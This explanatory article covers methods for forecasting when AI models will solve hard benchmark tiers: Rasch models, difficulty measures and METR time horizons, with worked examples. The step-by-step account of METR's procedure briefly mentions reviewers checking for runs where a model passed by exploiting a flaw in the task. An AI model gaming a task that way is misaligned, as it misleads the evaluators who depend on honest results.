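# Forecasting when AI will solve hard tasks by trading task difficulty against model generation

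## What it means to trade difficulty against model generation

AI developers and outside evaluators track progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers. Benchmark creators often sort the tasks into tiers by how hard they judge them to be. The best models of the day typically do well on the easy tiers and fail nearly everything in the hardest one. It is therefore difficult to forecast when models will solve the hardest tier, because scores that stay near zero have no trend to extend.

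One solution is to use the trend from the easier tiers. Suppose this year's models do as well on the hard tier as last year's models did on the middle tier. Moving forward one model generation (a cohort of models released around the same time) would then be equivalent to a fixed step in difficulty, and we could forecast scores on the hard tier from the scores models have already achieved on the middle tier.

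A current example from mathematics is FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred problems maintained by the research institute Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to ones for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of Tier 4 in the run reported in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced a new model in September 2026, reports a score of 98%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records a revision between the two results, in June 2026, that dealt with errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems. The two scores are therefore not strictly comparable, though corrections on that scale could explain only part of an 85-point rise.

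Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a new hardest tier of 68 problems that Paul Erdős posed and nobody had solved by August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them for their significance and difficulty. Five models each had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%, and the other four solved none. These scores give a forecaster little basis for estimating when a model will solve half of the problems.

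### The interchangeability assumption

As a formula, the assumption behind the borrowed trend is:

P(success) = σ(θ − b)

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability and b is the task's difficulty. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The model's chance of solving a task depends only on the gap θ − b, so gaining 2 units of ability changes that chance exactly as much as making the task 2 units easier. This is the interchangeability assumption. Statisticians call the formula the Rasch model. It is the simplest model in item response theory, a family of methods from educational testing that estimate ability and difficulty together from records of who solved which tasks. *CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the null hypothesis in a study of AI progress, because it assumes that a new generation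 has no extra advantage on hard tasks.

Ability (θ) and difficulty (b) are both measured in logits. The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). In logits, the formula becomes a subtraction, logit(p) = θ − b. A gap of 0 logits means a 50% chance of success, +1 means about 73%, +2 about 88% and +3 about 95%. Negative gaps mirror these, so −1 means about 27% and −3 about 5%. The zero point is arbitrary, since adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction.

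*Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026), which validates a test for students, explains that under Rasch's approach a bad fit is a reason to revise the test and not the model. Forecasters can't drop the hard tasks that fit badly, because those are the tasks whose solution dates they are trying to predict. They therefore need evidence that the formula describes how AI models behave.

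A model's difficulty-response curve plots its success rate against task difficulty, starting near 100% for easy tasks and falling towards 0% for hard ones. Under the formula, every model's curve has the same shape, so progress only shifts the curve along the difficulty axis. *CWE-bench* (2026) draws such curves for today's AI agents, using a Rasch model of their results on 250 computer-security tasks. On the task of median difficulty, the predicted chance of success is 77% for the strongest group of agents, 61% for the middle group and 42% for the weakest. In logits these are about 1.2, 0.4 and −0.3, so neighbouring groups are a little under 0.8 apart. On a task 2 logits harder, the same spacing would give about 31%, 17% and 9%. Even the strongest agent has a less than even predicted chance on each of 66 tasks. These figures illustrate the assumption of parallel curves but don't test it,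 because the Rasch model already assumes it and the groups differ more in strength than in age.

The Rasch model also holds discrimination constant, meaning how steeply success on a task rises with ability. A more flexible version gives each task its own steepness a:

logit(p) = a(θ − b)

A model one logit of ability above the halfway point reaches 73% when a = 1, 88% when a = 2, and only 62% when a = 0.5. *BRIDGE* (2026), which estimates how long a task takes humans from how models perform on it, found markedly steeper curves (higher a) for SWE-bench, a set of bug fixes in real software, than for GDPval, a set of professional work assignments. The same improvement in ability should therefore raise the SWE-bench score more than the GDPval score.

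### Three tiers, three generations

Take a benchmark whose tiers have difficulties 0, 2 and 4, and three model generations with abilities 1, 3 and 5. The formula gives these scores:

| | Easy tier (b = 0) | Middle tier (b = 2) | Hard tier (b = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 1 (θ = 1) | 73% | 27% | 5% |
| Generation 2 (θ = 3) | 95% | 73% | 27% |
| Generation 3 (θ = 5) | 99% | 95% | 73% |

Each generation scores as well on a tier as the previous generation did on the next easier one. Generation 1 gets 73% on the easy tier, Generation 2 gets 73% on the middle tier, and Generation 3 gets 73% on the hard tier. A reader who knew only the top row and that each generation adds 2 logits could fill in the rest of the table.

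Every tier gained exactly 2 logits with each new generation, but the gains in percentage points are uneven. From Generation 1 to Generation 2, the easy tier gains 22 points, the middle tier 46 and the hard tier 22. From Generation 2 to Generation 3, the gains are 4, 22 and 46. A change in ability moves scores a lot around 50% but very little near 0% (the floor) or 100% (the ceiling), so the tier whose scores are crossing the middle of the range gains the most. The largest gain moves from the middle tier to the hard one for this reason, not because Generation 3 is especially good at hard problems.

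Real results show the same effect. Meng and colleagues sorted software tasks by how long they take a human expert and compared yearly gains before and after September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model. On tasks of 15 minutes to an hour, the gain rose from 6 to 37 percentage points a year, while on tasks of under a minute it fell from 10 to roughly zero. A Rasch model with one steadily rising ability predicts gains of 39 and 2 points for the later period, which accounts for nearly all of the apparent shift towards harder tasks. It underestimates the gain on tasks of over four hours, predicting 13 points a year when the observed gain was 21.

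*Intelligence per Watt* (2025) found something similar for models that run on a user's own machine. By 2025 these models scored 98–99% on the three easiest levels of chat queries. On the fourth level, they rose from 18% in 2023 to 93%, a gain of about 4 logits. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the study set each query's level by the smallest model that could solve it in August 2025, which partly builds high scores for 2025 models into the labels.

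### What floors and ceilings do to a forecast

Scores on the hard tier start at the floor, near zero, where they carry the least information. On 68 equally hard problems, a model with a 1% chance on each would score zero about half the time, and a model with a 0.01% chance would almost always score zero. They are 4.6 logits apart, more than two generations in the example above, yet a single run would often fail to separate them. The floor can also bias the difficulty estimates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models and whole benchmarks on one scale, warns that it probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, since few models do well on them and most of the data lie on the flat part of the S-curve. A forecast based on such an overestimate would predict success too late.

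GPT-5.5 scores about 75% on FrontierMath Tier 4, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, and GPT-6 Astra scores 98%, a difference of 2.8 logits. Astra solved 2 of the 68 Erdős problems, which corresponds to −3.5 logits. If ability and difficulty trade as the formula requires, GPT-5.5 should have had roughly a 0.2% chance on an Erdős problem, which fits its score of zero. A future model as far ahead of Astra as Astra is ahead of GPT-5.5 should then solve about a third of them. But this forecast depends heavily on Astra's Tier 4 score, which is near the maximum. If Astra had scored 95%, the same calculation would give 16%, and if it had scored 99%, it would give 50%. Tier 4 has only 43 problems, so a single problem changes the score by more than two percentage points.

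The sum also treats the 68 problems as equally hard, which they clearly aren't. In extra attempts outside the benchmark run, mostly with larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra solved one problem six times out of six and another four times out of four, but for most of the rest it failed all two to five attempts. A score of 3% for the tier averages over a few problems well within the model's reach and many far beyond it. When difficulty varies this much, the tier's average rises more gradually with ability than the success rate on any single problem would.

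### Three claims in one

The worked example combines three properties that forecasters often conflate: tasks have the same order of difficulty for all models, the difficulty-response curve shifts in parallel, and ability grows at a steady rate over time. A common order of difficulty is necessary but not sufficient for a parallel shift, and neither depends on how fast ability grows.

The evidence for a common order is fairly good within one subject. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) pooled many runs into six groups, mostly by model. Any given run solved only some problems, but of the 165 solved at least once, at least two groups solved 140, and lower tiers had higher solve rates. The main exception was ChatGPT Agent, the only system with web search, which solved 14 problems that no other group solved. The order given by the tier labels is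 harder to see in newer models. The Decoder reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4, though any gap between tiers would be small when scores are that high.

A common order of difficulty looks doubtful across subjects. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) compares models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which condenses many benchmarks into one score. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 overall, by 166 to 164, but trails it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. Some maths problem may well be easier than a given coding task for Astra but harder than that task for Fable 5.1. Unequal discrimination can also change the order. For example, a model of ability 1 has a 12% chance on a steep task (b = 2, a = 2) and 32% on a shallow one (b = 2.5, a = 0.5), whereas a model of ability 4 has 98% and 68%. Without a common order, the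 hard tier has no fixed place on the scale, so a forecaster can't justify using one tier's history as a guide to another, and models might even solve the hard tier first.

If the order holds but the shift isn't parallel, a forecaster can still say which tier will fall next, but can't use one exchange rate between difficulty and generation for every tier. A generation that adds 2 logits on the middle tier might add 1 or 3 on the hard one. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, provide some support for a parallel shift. On software tasks from the evaluation organisation METR, a fit with one slope for all models predicted held-out results better than a fit with a separate slope for each, on 11 of 12 measures. Other results point to extra gains on harder tasks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that newer generations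 brought more tasks within reach on all six of its benchmarks. The gains were concentrated on harder tasks in four of them, significantly so in three. Meng and colleagues put the extra gain on hard competitive-programming problems at about 0.4 logits, enough to raise a solve rate from 18% to 25%. This departs from the formula, but by a small amount compared with the 2-logit steps in the example.

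A parallel shift also doesn't make the tiers evenly spaced. Nguyen and Fithian estimate that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is a much easier jump for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026), a benchmark of simulated scientific investigations, shows a far sharper break. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solves 96% of its five-stage outbreak campaigns but only 6% of the eight-stage ones, in which older results drop out of the text available to the model. The three extra stages lower its log-odds of success by almost 6 logits. A forecast that assumed equal steps based on the easier tiers would have been badly wrong about the eight-stage campaigns.

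The formula doesn't include time, so steady growth is a separate assumption. Nguyen and Fithian make this point about METR's well-known chart of rising AI capability, where the fit doesn't use release dates and people observe the exponential trend afterwards. If growth speeds up or slows down, the forecaster still knows how much more ability the hard tier requires, but the predicted date no longer holds. Suppose the best model has ability 5 and the target tier has difficulty 9, so an even chance of success requires 4 more logits. That takes 16 months at 3 logits a year, 8 months at 6, and 32 months at 1.5.

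Forecasters measure difficulty and model generation in different ways. Time-horizon forecasts, such as METR's, measure difficulty by the time a human expert needs and generation by release date. Item-response forecasts estimate difficulty from which models solved which tasks, then track the models' estimated abilities across release dates. Scaling-law forecasts use training compute, model size or data instead of generation, and measure a task's difficulty by the compute at which the fitted curve reaches a chosen score.

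## Choosing a measure of task difficulty

A forecast that trades difficulty against model generation has to place every task on a difficulty scale, including those no model has solved. Forecasters use four measures: the time a human expert needs, a label that people assign (such as a contest level or an expert's tier), a statistical estimate from models' successes and failures, and the weakest model that solves the task. People can provide a time or a label before any model has solved the task. Measures based on model results track difficulty for models more closely, but they provide almost no information about a task that every model fails.

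### Human completion time

Most forecasts that measure difficulty in human time rely on METR's software tasks. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR times software engineers' attempts at each task, typically about four in all, and takes the geometric mean of the successful ones (a one-hour and a four-hour success average to two hours). METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the 228 tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate for those.

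This is expensive. In a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (abstractapplic, 2025), METR researcher Thomas Kwa wrote that METR had made about the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars, and had already spent over $150,000. When METR (2026) expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks, the number that take people eight hours or more rose only from 14 to 31. METR also revised the human times of 26 existing tasks.

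Long tasks matter most to a forecast, but the human completion times for these tasks are the least certain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that METR has far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and more often has to guess how long the very long ones take humans. Partly for this reason, the time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, about 12 hours, had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), extends the task suite. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take humans much longer.

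Errors in these times may matter less than expected. Worried that contractors had a financial incentive to exaggerate task times, abstractapplic reran METR's analysis without the tasks that had only estimated times, and the trend barely changed. METR may have corrected its estimates well, or the estimates may have hardly mattered because AIs had never solved most of those tasks. In the second case, the errors will start to matter as models begin to solve those tasks.

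In November 2026, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) made a more thorough check. METR's analysis treats each human time as exact, but this one carried the uncertainty in those times through to the results. The time horizon is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, and the doubling time is how long the best models' horizon takes to double. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons were less certain. Their confidence intervals widened by 14%, and counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3.

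If every recorded task time is too short by the same factor, every horizon is too short by that factor too. On a logarithmic scale, this moves the trend line without changing its slope, so the doubling time stays the same. But the forecast date can shift if the target's length comes from outside the task suite, such as from a company's records of how long its own projects take. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about five months if horizons double every four months and eight months if they double every seven. If the target is a task from the same suite, its recorded time is wrong by the same factor, so the error cancels.

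An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time as well. Stronger engineers may have attempted the harder tasks, a possibility that ErnestScribbler raises and the public data can't rule out. Suppose this made a true tenfold increase in length appear in the records as an eightfold one. A model generation that seems to have achieved 3 doublings would then have achieved 3.3, and the real doubling time would be about 10% shorter than the measured one.

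### Where length hardly predicts failure

Even perfectly measured times are useful only if longer tasks are harder for models. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* examined this on nine existing benchmarks, using the slope, which is how many logits of success a model loses when task length doubles. On METR's own suite the average slope was about 0.6, so each doubling multiplies the odds of failure by 1.8, and making a task ten times as long lowers success by about 2 logits. METR set a minimum slope of 0.25, which corresponds to a reduction of only 0.8 logits for a task ten times as long. It left a benchmark out of the main analysis if more than half of the models tested on it fell below that minimum.

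In video understanding, the length of a video only weakly predicts whether a model will answer questions about it correctly. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from that decline, METR calculated that the model would stay above 50% until videos were over 1,000 minutes long. Long videos contain a lot of irrelevant footage, which might have hidden an effect of length, so METR also ran GPT-4o mini on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, where annotators have marked the segments that matter. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by only 0.9 percentage points, and the confidence interval included zero. METR suspects that a question about a long video takes about as many steps to answer as a question about a short one. People can also skip ahead, so a video's length is a poor guide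 to how long a person needs to answer.

On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive-programming problems, length predicted failure more strongly than on METR's own tasks. METR attributes this to the longer problems also being harder in other ways. GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, fell in between. Human time appeared to predict failure well for GPT-4 Turbo but only weakly for the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did almost as well on the long questions as on the short ones. However, the test has few questions and a narrow range of lengths, and incorrect answer keys could produce the same pattern. If the weakening is real, the difficulty-response curve has changed shape between generations, and a slope from older models would give misleading forecasts for newer ones.

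A wrong slope also distorts the horizon. For benchmarks that publish only an overall score, METR assumed a slope of 0.6. The true slope on LiveCodeBench is much steeper, so o4-mini's high score gave it a far longer horizon than its results on the separate difficulty levels supported. If every task in a benchmark takes a person one hour and a model scores 88%, or 2 logits, its horizon comes out at about 10 hours with a slope of 0.6 and about 3 hours with a slope of 1.2.

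Human time also does not measure difficulty consistently across domains. In the 2025 data, models had horizons of 50 to over 200 minutes on software, mathematics and science questions, and these horizons doubled every two to six months. On tasks that involve operating a computer through its visual interface, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, although they grew at a similar rate. A computer-use task that takes a person an hour was therefore much harder for a model than an hour-long programming task. Tesla's self-driving software improved more slowly than models in either group, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months.

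### Labels from people

Labelling a problem's difficulty takes much less effort than timing an attempt at it. Whoever writes or reviews the problem can mark it as easy, medium or hard at the same time, and often has to anyway, as contest organisers do. The label can also reflect knowledge that a solving time doesn't capture, such as whether a proof needs an unusual idea.

Difficulty labels don't show how much harder one level is than the next. Cybench, a set of computer-security challenges, has levels from "very easy" to "hard", and the fastest human teams took from under 5 minutes to over 24 hours to solve the challenges. A handful of levels therefore covers an almost 300-fold range of times, and a forecaster who numbers them 1, 2, 3 and so on assumes equal steps without measuring them.

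Converting labels to times replaces one assumption with others. To include a practice version of the AIME, a school mathematics contest with 15 questions in 180 minutes, METR assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest. It then adjusted the times for the chance that a strong contestant answers correctly, which it estimated at 98% for the first question and 10% for the last. These are reasonable guesses by someone who had taken the contest four times, but the growth rate of the resulting horizon depends on them.

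Labels can also rank tasks in an order that doesn't match their difficulty for models. SWE-Lancer consists of real freelance programming jobs, so the natural label is the price the client paid. METR found no significant relation between a job's price range and the success of OpenAI's o1. Prices probably reflect urgency and the client's budget as well as difficulty. Expert tiers have ranked tasks more reliably than prices, at least until models score close to the maximum on all of them.

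Language models can now produce labels too, at almost no cost. *BRIDGE* tested this by giving Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 task descriptions and some reference points, then asking how many minutes an expert would need. On Cybench, both models ranked the tasks roughly correctly but consistently overestimated the times. On SWE-bench Verified, where people have sorted the 500 tasks into four time bands, the models' estimates bunched together and barely separated the longer bands. This is a serious flaw for forecasting, because the distance between difficulty tiers determines the forecast date.

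### Difficulty estimated from models' results

BRIDGE, published in February 2026, aimed mainly to avoid having to time humans on new benchmarks. It started from a table of which models solved which tasks, covering METR's 170 original tasks and four other benchmarks. Where METR had run a model on a task several times, BRIDGE counted the task as solved if at least half of the runs succeeded. The table had results in 51% of its cells. BRIDGE used the two-parameter model to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty and discrimination from these results.

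The difficulties that come out have no natural unit. BRIDGE supplied one by fitting a straight line on the METR tasks, where human times exist:

log(human time) = slope × difficulty + intercept

Each extra unit of difficulty multiplies human time by 2.26, so a tenfold increase in time corresponds to about 2.8 units. The line explains 81% of the variation in log time (R² = 0.81). That is a close fit for two such different measures, but METR's tasks range from one second to 16 hours, and a wide range tends to raise R². If the tasks were spread evenly over that range on a log scale, the typical error for a single task would be about a factor of four.

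BRIDGE then used the line to predict times on other benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, the median prediction rose from each time band to the next, and the predictions matched the bands much better than the language models' guesses did. On Cybench, 92.3% of the predictions were between half and double the actual time, but R² was only 0.45. This combination suggests that the tasks in this check covered a fairly narrow range of times. When BRIDGE deleted 70% of the results at random and estimated difficulty again, the new estimates still had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the originals.

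The method avoids paying human experts but requires running many models, which can also be expensive. BRIDGE used only 38 of the 75 machine-learning competitions in MLE-bench because of the computation they require.

Estimating a task's difficulty from model results requires at least one success. BRIDGE dropped the Cybench tasks that no model had solved because their difficulty estimates would be unreliable. Any estimate for such a task comes mostly from the statistician's prior assumptions. A forecaster can instead estimate how long the task would take a person and convert that time to a difficulty using the fitted line between the two. The forecast then depends on the line staying straight, even at task lengths where models have hardly any successes.

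### A bend in the line

Nguyen and Fithian tested the straight line on METR's newer data, with 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Their first model is:

logit(p) = α − β f(log₂ t)

Here α is the AI's ability, t is the human time, β is a slope common to all AIs, and f converts human time into difficulty. In METR's standard analysis, f is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a model in which f can be any smooth curve that never falls. Their second, fuller model also let tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. On all 12 of their measures, both models predicted results on held-out tasks better than the straight line did.

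The fitted curve is close to straight over most of its range but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes. In METR's suite, a task that takes an engineer 25 minutes is hardly more difficult for an AI than one that takes 3 minutes. This is consistent with BRIDGE's good fit, because the flat stretch covers about 4 of the 16 doublings in task length between one second and 16 hours, so a straight line can fit well overall and still be wrong there.

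This is why a tenfold rise in horizon requires different gains in ability at different task lengths. A horizon grows when ability catches up with the difficulty of longer tasks, so where difficulty barely rises with length, a small gain in ability lengthens the horizon a lot. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of length adds 0.1 logits of difficulty on the flat stretch and 0.6 beyond it. Going from 3 to 30 minutes and going from 30 minutes to 5 hours are both 3.3 doublings, but the first takes 0.3 logits of ability and the second takes 2. If ability grows by a steady 2 logits a year, the first rise takes two months and the second takes a year. Someone who saw only the horizons would think that progress had suddenly slowed, even though ability had grown at the same pace throughout.

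The bend mostly changes the horizons of older AIs, especially six from around the time of GPT-4 with METR horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of the new estimates fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest AIs, the straight and curved versions give nearly the same horizons. Nguyen and Fithian also found that METR's published horizons, after rescaling, match their own ability estimates almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than their corrected horizons do. METR's chart therefore seems to be a good record of ability, even where its labels in minutes are inaccurate. A forecaster can extrapolate ability directly and use the curve only once, to convert the target's human time into a difficulty.

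The suite's longest tasks take people about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why the curve should stay straight beyond that. A project of 160 working hours is 2.4 doublings longer. A straight-line forecast will predict success too late if the curve flattens again before that point, and too early if it steepens.

### The weakest model that solves the task

For the simplest measure based on model results, the forecaster runs a series of models on the task, from weakest to strongest, and records which one succeeds first. *Intelligence per Watt* graded its chat queries this way. The forecaster only has to run the models, not do any statistics, and the result is easy to explain.

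The method assumes that a stronger model can solve everything a weaker one can. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception with 2,876 items, shows that this can be false. GPT-6 Astra came first outright in 11 of 21 abilities and tied for first in three more, but trailed Qwen-3.8-Max on recognising colours and on grounding abstract concepts. Qwen trailed Seed-Evolving on counting. A counting item could therefore be rated easy or hard depending on which models are in the series.

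More attempts can make a task look easier, because a single success is enough to make it look easy. A model with a 5% chance of solving a task has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. Lucky successes are rarer than this in practice because repeated runs are not fully independent. In METR's data, when the same AI attempted the same task several times, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that independent runs would have agreed in only about 60%. The agreement also suggests that particular AIs suit particular tasks in ways that a single difficulty number leaves out.

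Finally, this measure puts all the unsolved tasks in one group at the top of the difficulty scale, so it can't distinguish tasks that were just out of reach from tasks that were far beyond the models. On HumanSightBench, eight models with three runs each left 461 items (16%) unsolved before GPT-6 Astra was added to the comparison.

### Circular difficulty

Measuring difficulty by model results is circular when a forecaster uses the measure to show that models progress evenly. The weakest-model measure, for example, defines a task's level as the first generation that solves it. Every generation therefore advances by exactly one level, whether it can handle tasks 10% longer than before or a hundred times longer.

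In item response theory the circularity is only partial, and harder to spot. Suppose an older generation scores 27% on a middle tier and 5% on a hard tier, and a newer one scores 73% and 50%. In logits, the middle tier has gained 2 and the hard tier 3, so progress was uneven. The Rasch model allows only one gain per generation, and one distance between the tiers. The compromise that fits the logits best is a gain of 2.5 on both tiers:

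| | Middle tier, actual | Middle tier, fitted | Hard tier, actual | Hard tier, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older generation | 27% | 22% | 5% | 6% |
| Newer generation | 73% | 78% | 50% | 44% |

The fitted scores are all within about 6 points of the actual scores, a gap that could easily be noise. A chart of the fitted values would show two parallel curves, as any Rasch fit does. To judge whether progress was even, a forecaster has to examine the gaps between actual and fitted scores, or use a difficulty scale that doesn't depend on the newer models' results. Such a scale can be based on older models alone or on how long the tasks take humans.

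BRIDGE only partly avoids the problem. Its theoretical argument for the straight line assumes that ability rises steadily over time and that horizons grow exponentially, so the argument can't also be evidence for steady progress. The fit to human times is real evidence, because METR timed its engineers without reference to any model's results. BRIDGE also estimates that horizons double about every six months, and presents this as independent support for METR's trend. But some agreement is unsurprising, because BRIDGE converts difficulty into time using METR's tasks and human times, and the table it starts from includes METR's results.

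### Tasks that are easy for people but not for models

Human times and labels have the opposite weakness, because models can fail at tasks that people find trivial. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) collected 544 prompts of this kind. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The researchers accepted an original prompt only if people could solve it without special knowledge and at least one of five current models failed it at least once in four attempts.

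The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants of a prompt. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with perception than with text.

Single-try scores of 96% to 98% are lower than human time predicts. For a model with a 12-hour horizon and METR's average slope of 0.6 logits per doubling, a prompt that takes a person 30 seconds is 10.5 doublings shorter than the horizon. That puts the model 6.3 logits above an even chance of success, for a predicted failure rate of about 0.2%. The observed failure rates of 2% to 4% are ten to twenty times higher. Part of the difference comes from choosing prompts that a model had already failed, so the exam doesn't measure how common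 such failures are in ordinary use. But the results do show that tasks that take people little time can still be hard for models, particularly when they involve looking at a picture.

Difficulty also depends on what counts as success. The top five models scored 100% on the exam when one correct answer in four tries was enough, so by the weakest-model measure none of its tasks would be hard for them. But a company that wants to automate a process needs the right answer every time, and by that standard the models are still some way from solving these tasks.

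### Which measure for which forecast

For an unsolved tier, the most defensible approach combines two measures. Model results show how far apart the solved tasks are, human times or labels place the unsolved ones, and a fitted curve connects the two. The right emphasis depends on the forecast:

| Forecast | Measure to use | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| When models will complete long projects in one field | Human completion time | That length still predicts failure for the newest models, and how many of the long times are guesses |
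| When models will reach the next contest level or expert tier | Human labels, with spacing from past model results | That recent models still score lower on the higher tiers |
| How the next generation will score on a benchmark that models partly solve | Difficulty estimated from older models' results | How well those estimates predict newer models' scores |
| Which individual tasks the next model in a series might solve | Weakest model that solves the task | That stronger models rarely fail where weaker ones succeed |
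| When models will be reliable at everyday tasks | Difficulty estimated from models' results, counting only consistent success | That the tasks weren't chosen because models fail them |

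## Forecasting with time horizons

A time horizon expresses a model's ability in the same unit as a task's difficulty, the hours a human expert would need. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's version in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, and many forecasts of AI software work now use it. A four-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which lists its estimates for each model.

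### METR's procedure

The calculation has five steps:

1. METR times human experts on a set of tasks. The original 170 comprised 66 single-step tasks of 1 to 30 seconds, 97 software tasks of one minute to 30 hours, and seven machine-learning research tasks of eight hours each. One of the shortest asks which of four files is a shell script. One of the longest asks for a tool that tests trading strategies to run 30 times faster. Engineers made over 800 attempts, and on the two sets of longer tasks only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded.
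2. METR runs the model on every task several times, inside a scaffold that gives it tools. Kwa and colleagues made about eight runs per task, and METR now makes six. Software scores each run as a pass or a fail, and reviewers look for runs in which the model passed by exploiting a flaw in the task.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. Tasks from large families of similar tasks get less weight, so that no family dominates the fit.
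4. METR reads off the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%. These are the model's 50% and 80% horizons.
5. METR repeats this for other leading models and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the 50% horizon against release date. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

The curve in step 3 has the formula:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the task's human time, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, in logits per doubling of task length. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the predicted chance of success is 50%. An 80% chance requires 1.39 logits, so the 80% horizon is 1.39/β doublings shorter than h. With a slope of 0.6, about the average on METR's tasks, the difference is 2.3 doublings, which makes the 80% horizon about one fifth of h.

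Step 3 contains the interchangeability assumption. The model's ability is the logarithm of its horizon, the task's difficulty is the logarithm of the human time, and only the gap between them matters. If every model had the same β, doubling a model's horizon would raise its chance of success as much as halving the task's length. METR relaxes this by fitting a separate β for each model, so two models that are both two doublings short of a task can have different chances of solving it. Each model still has a 50% chance of solving a task as long as its own horizon.

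Steady growth enters the method only at step 5, where a straight line on a logarithmic scale means that horizons double at regular intervals. METR compared this exponential trend with a linear and a hyperbolic one for models released from 2019 to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. It also rejected an S-shaped trend because it had seen no sign of growth slowing. This is good evidence of exponential growth over those six years, but a forecaster who extends the line must assume that the same growth will continue.

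### From a horizon to a date

If the current horizon is h, the target length is T and the doubling time is D months, the wait is:

months = D × log₂(T/h)

For a model with a 4-hour horizon, a target of 64 hours is 16 times as long, or four doublings away. The trend reaches it in 16 months if the horizon doubles every four months, and in 28 months if it doubles every seven.

If the slope is 0.6, the model with a 4-hour time horizon has an 8% chance of completing a 64-hour task today and a 92% chance of completing a 15-minute one. After the horizon doubles four times, a later model would have a 50% chance on the 64-hour task and a 92% chance on a 4-hour one. Each success rate has moved to tasks 16 times as long, which is a parallel shift of the difficulty-response curve.

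For 80% reliability, the forecaster has to add the distance between the two horizons. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, that is another 2.3 doublings, or about 9 months at four months per doubling:

| Target, starting from a 4-hour horizon | Doublings needed | Wait at 4 months per doubling | Wait at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-hour tasks, 50% success | 4.0 | 16 months | 28 months |
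| 64-hour tasks, 80% success | 6.3 | 25 months | 44 months |
| 167-hour tasks (a working month), 50% success | 5.4 | 22 months | 38 months |
| 167-hour tasks, 80% success | 7.7 | 31 months | 54 months |

An error in the starting horizon shifts every forecast date by the same amount. If the true horizon is 2 hours instead of 4, each date is one doubling time later. An error in the doubling time matters more the further away the target is. Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope of the trend than in any single model's horizon, because a task set that happens to be easy raises the horizons of all models together.

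Starting from the trend line is also safer than starting from the latest record. OpenAI's o3 was clearly above the long-run trend when it came out in April 2025. A forecast that starts from such a model assumes that later models will keep the same lead over the trend. If the doubling time is four months, a lead of half a doubling makes every forecast date two months earlier.

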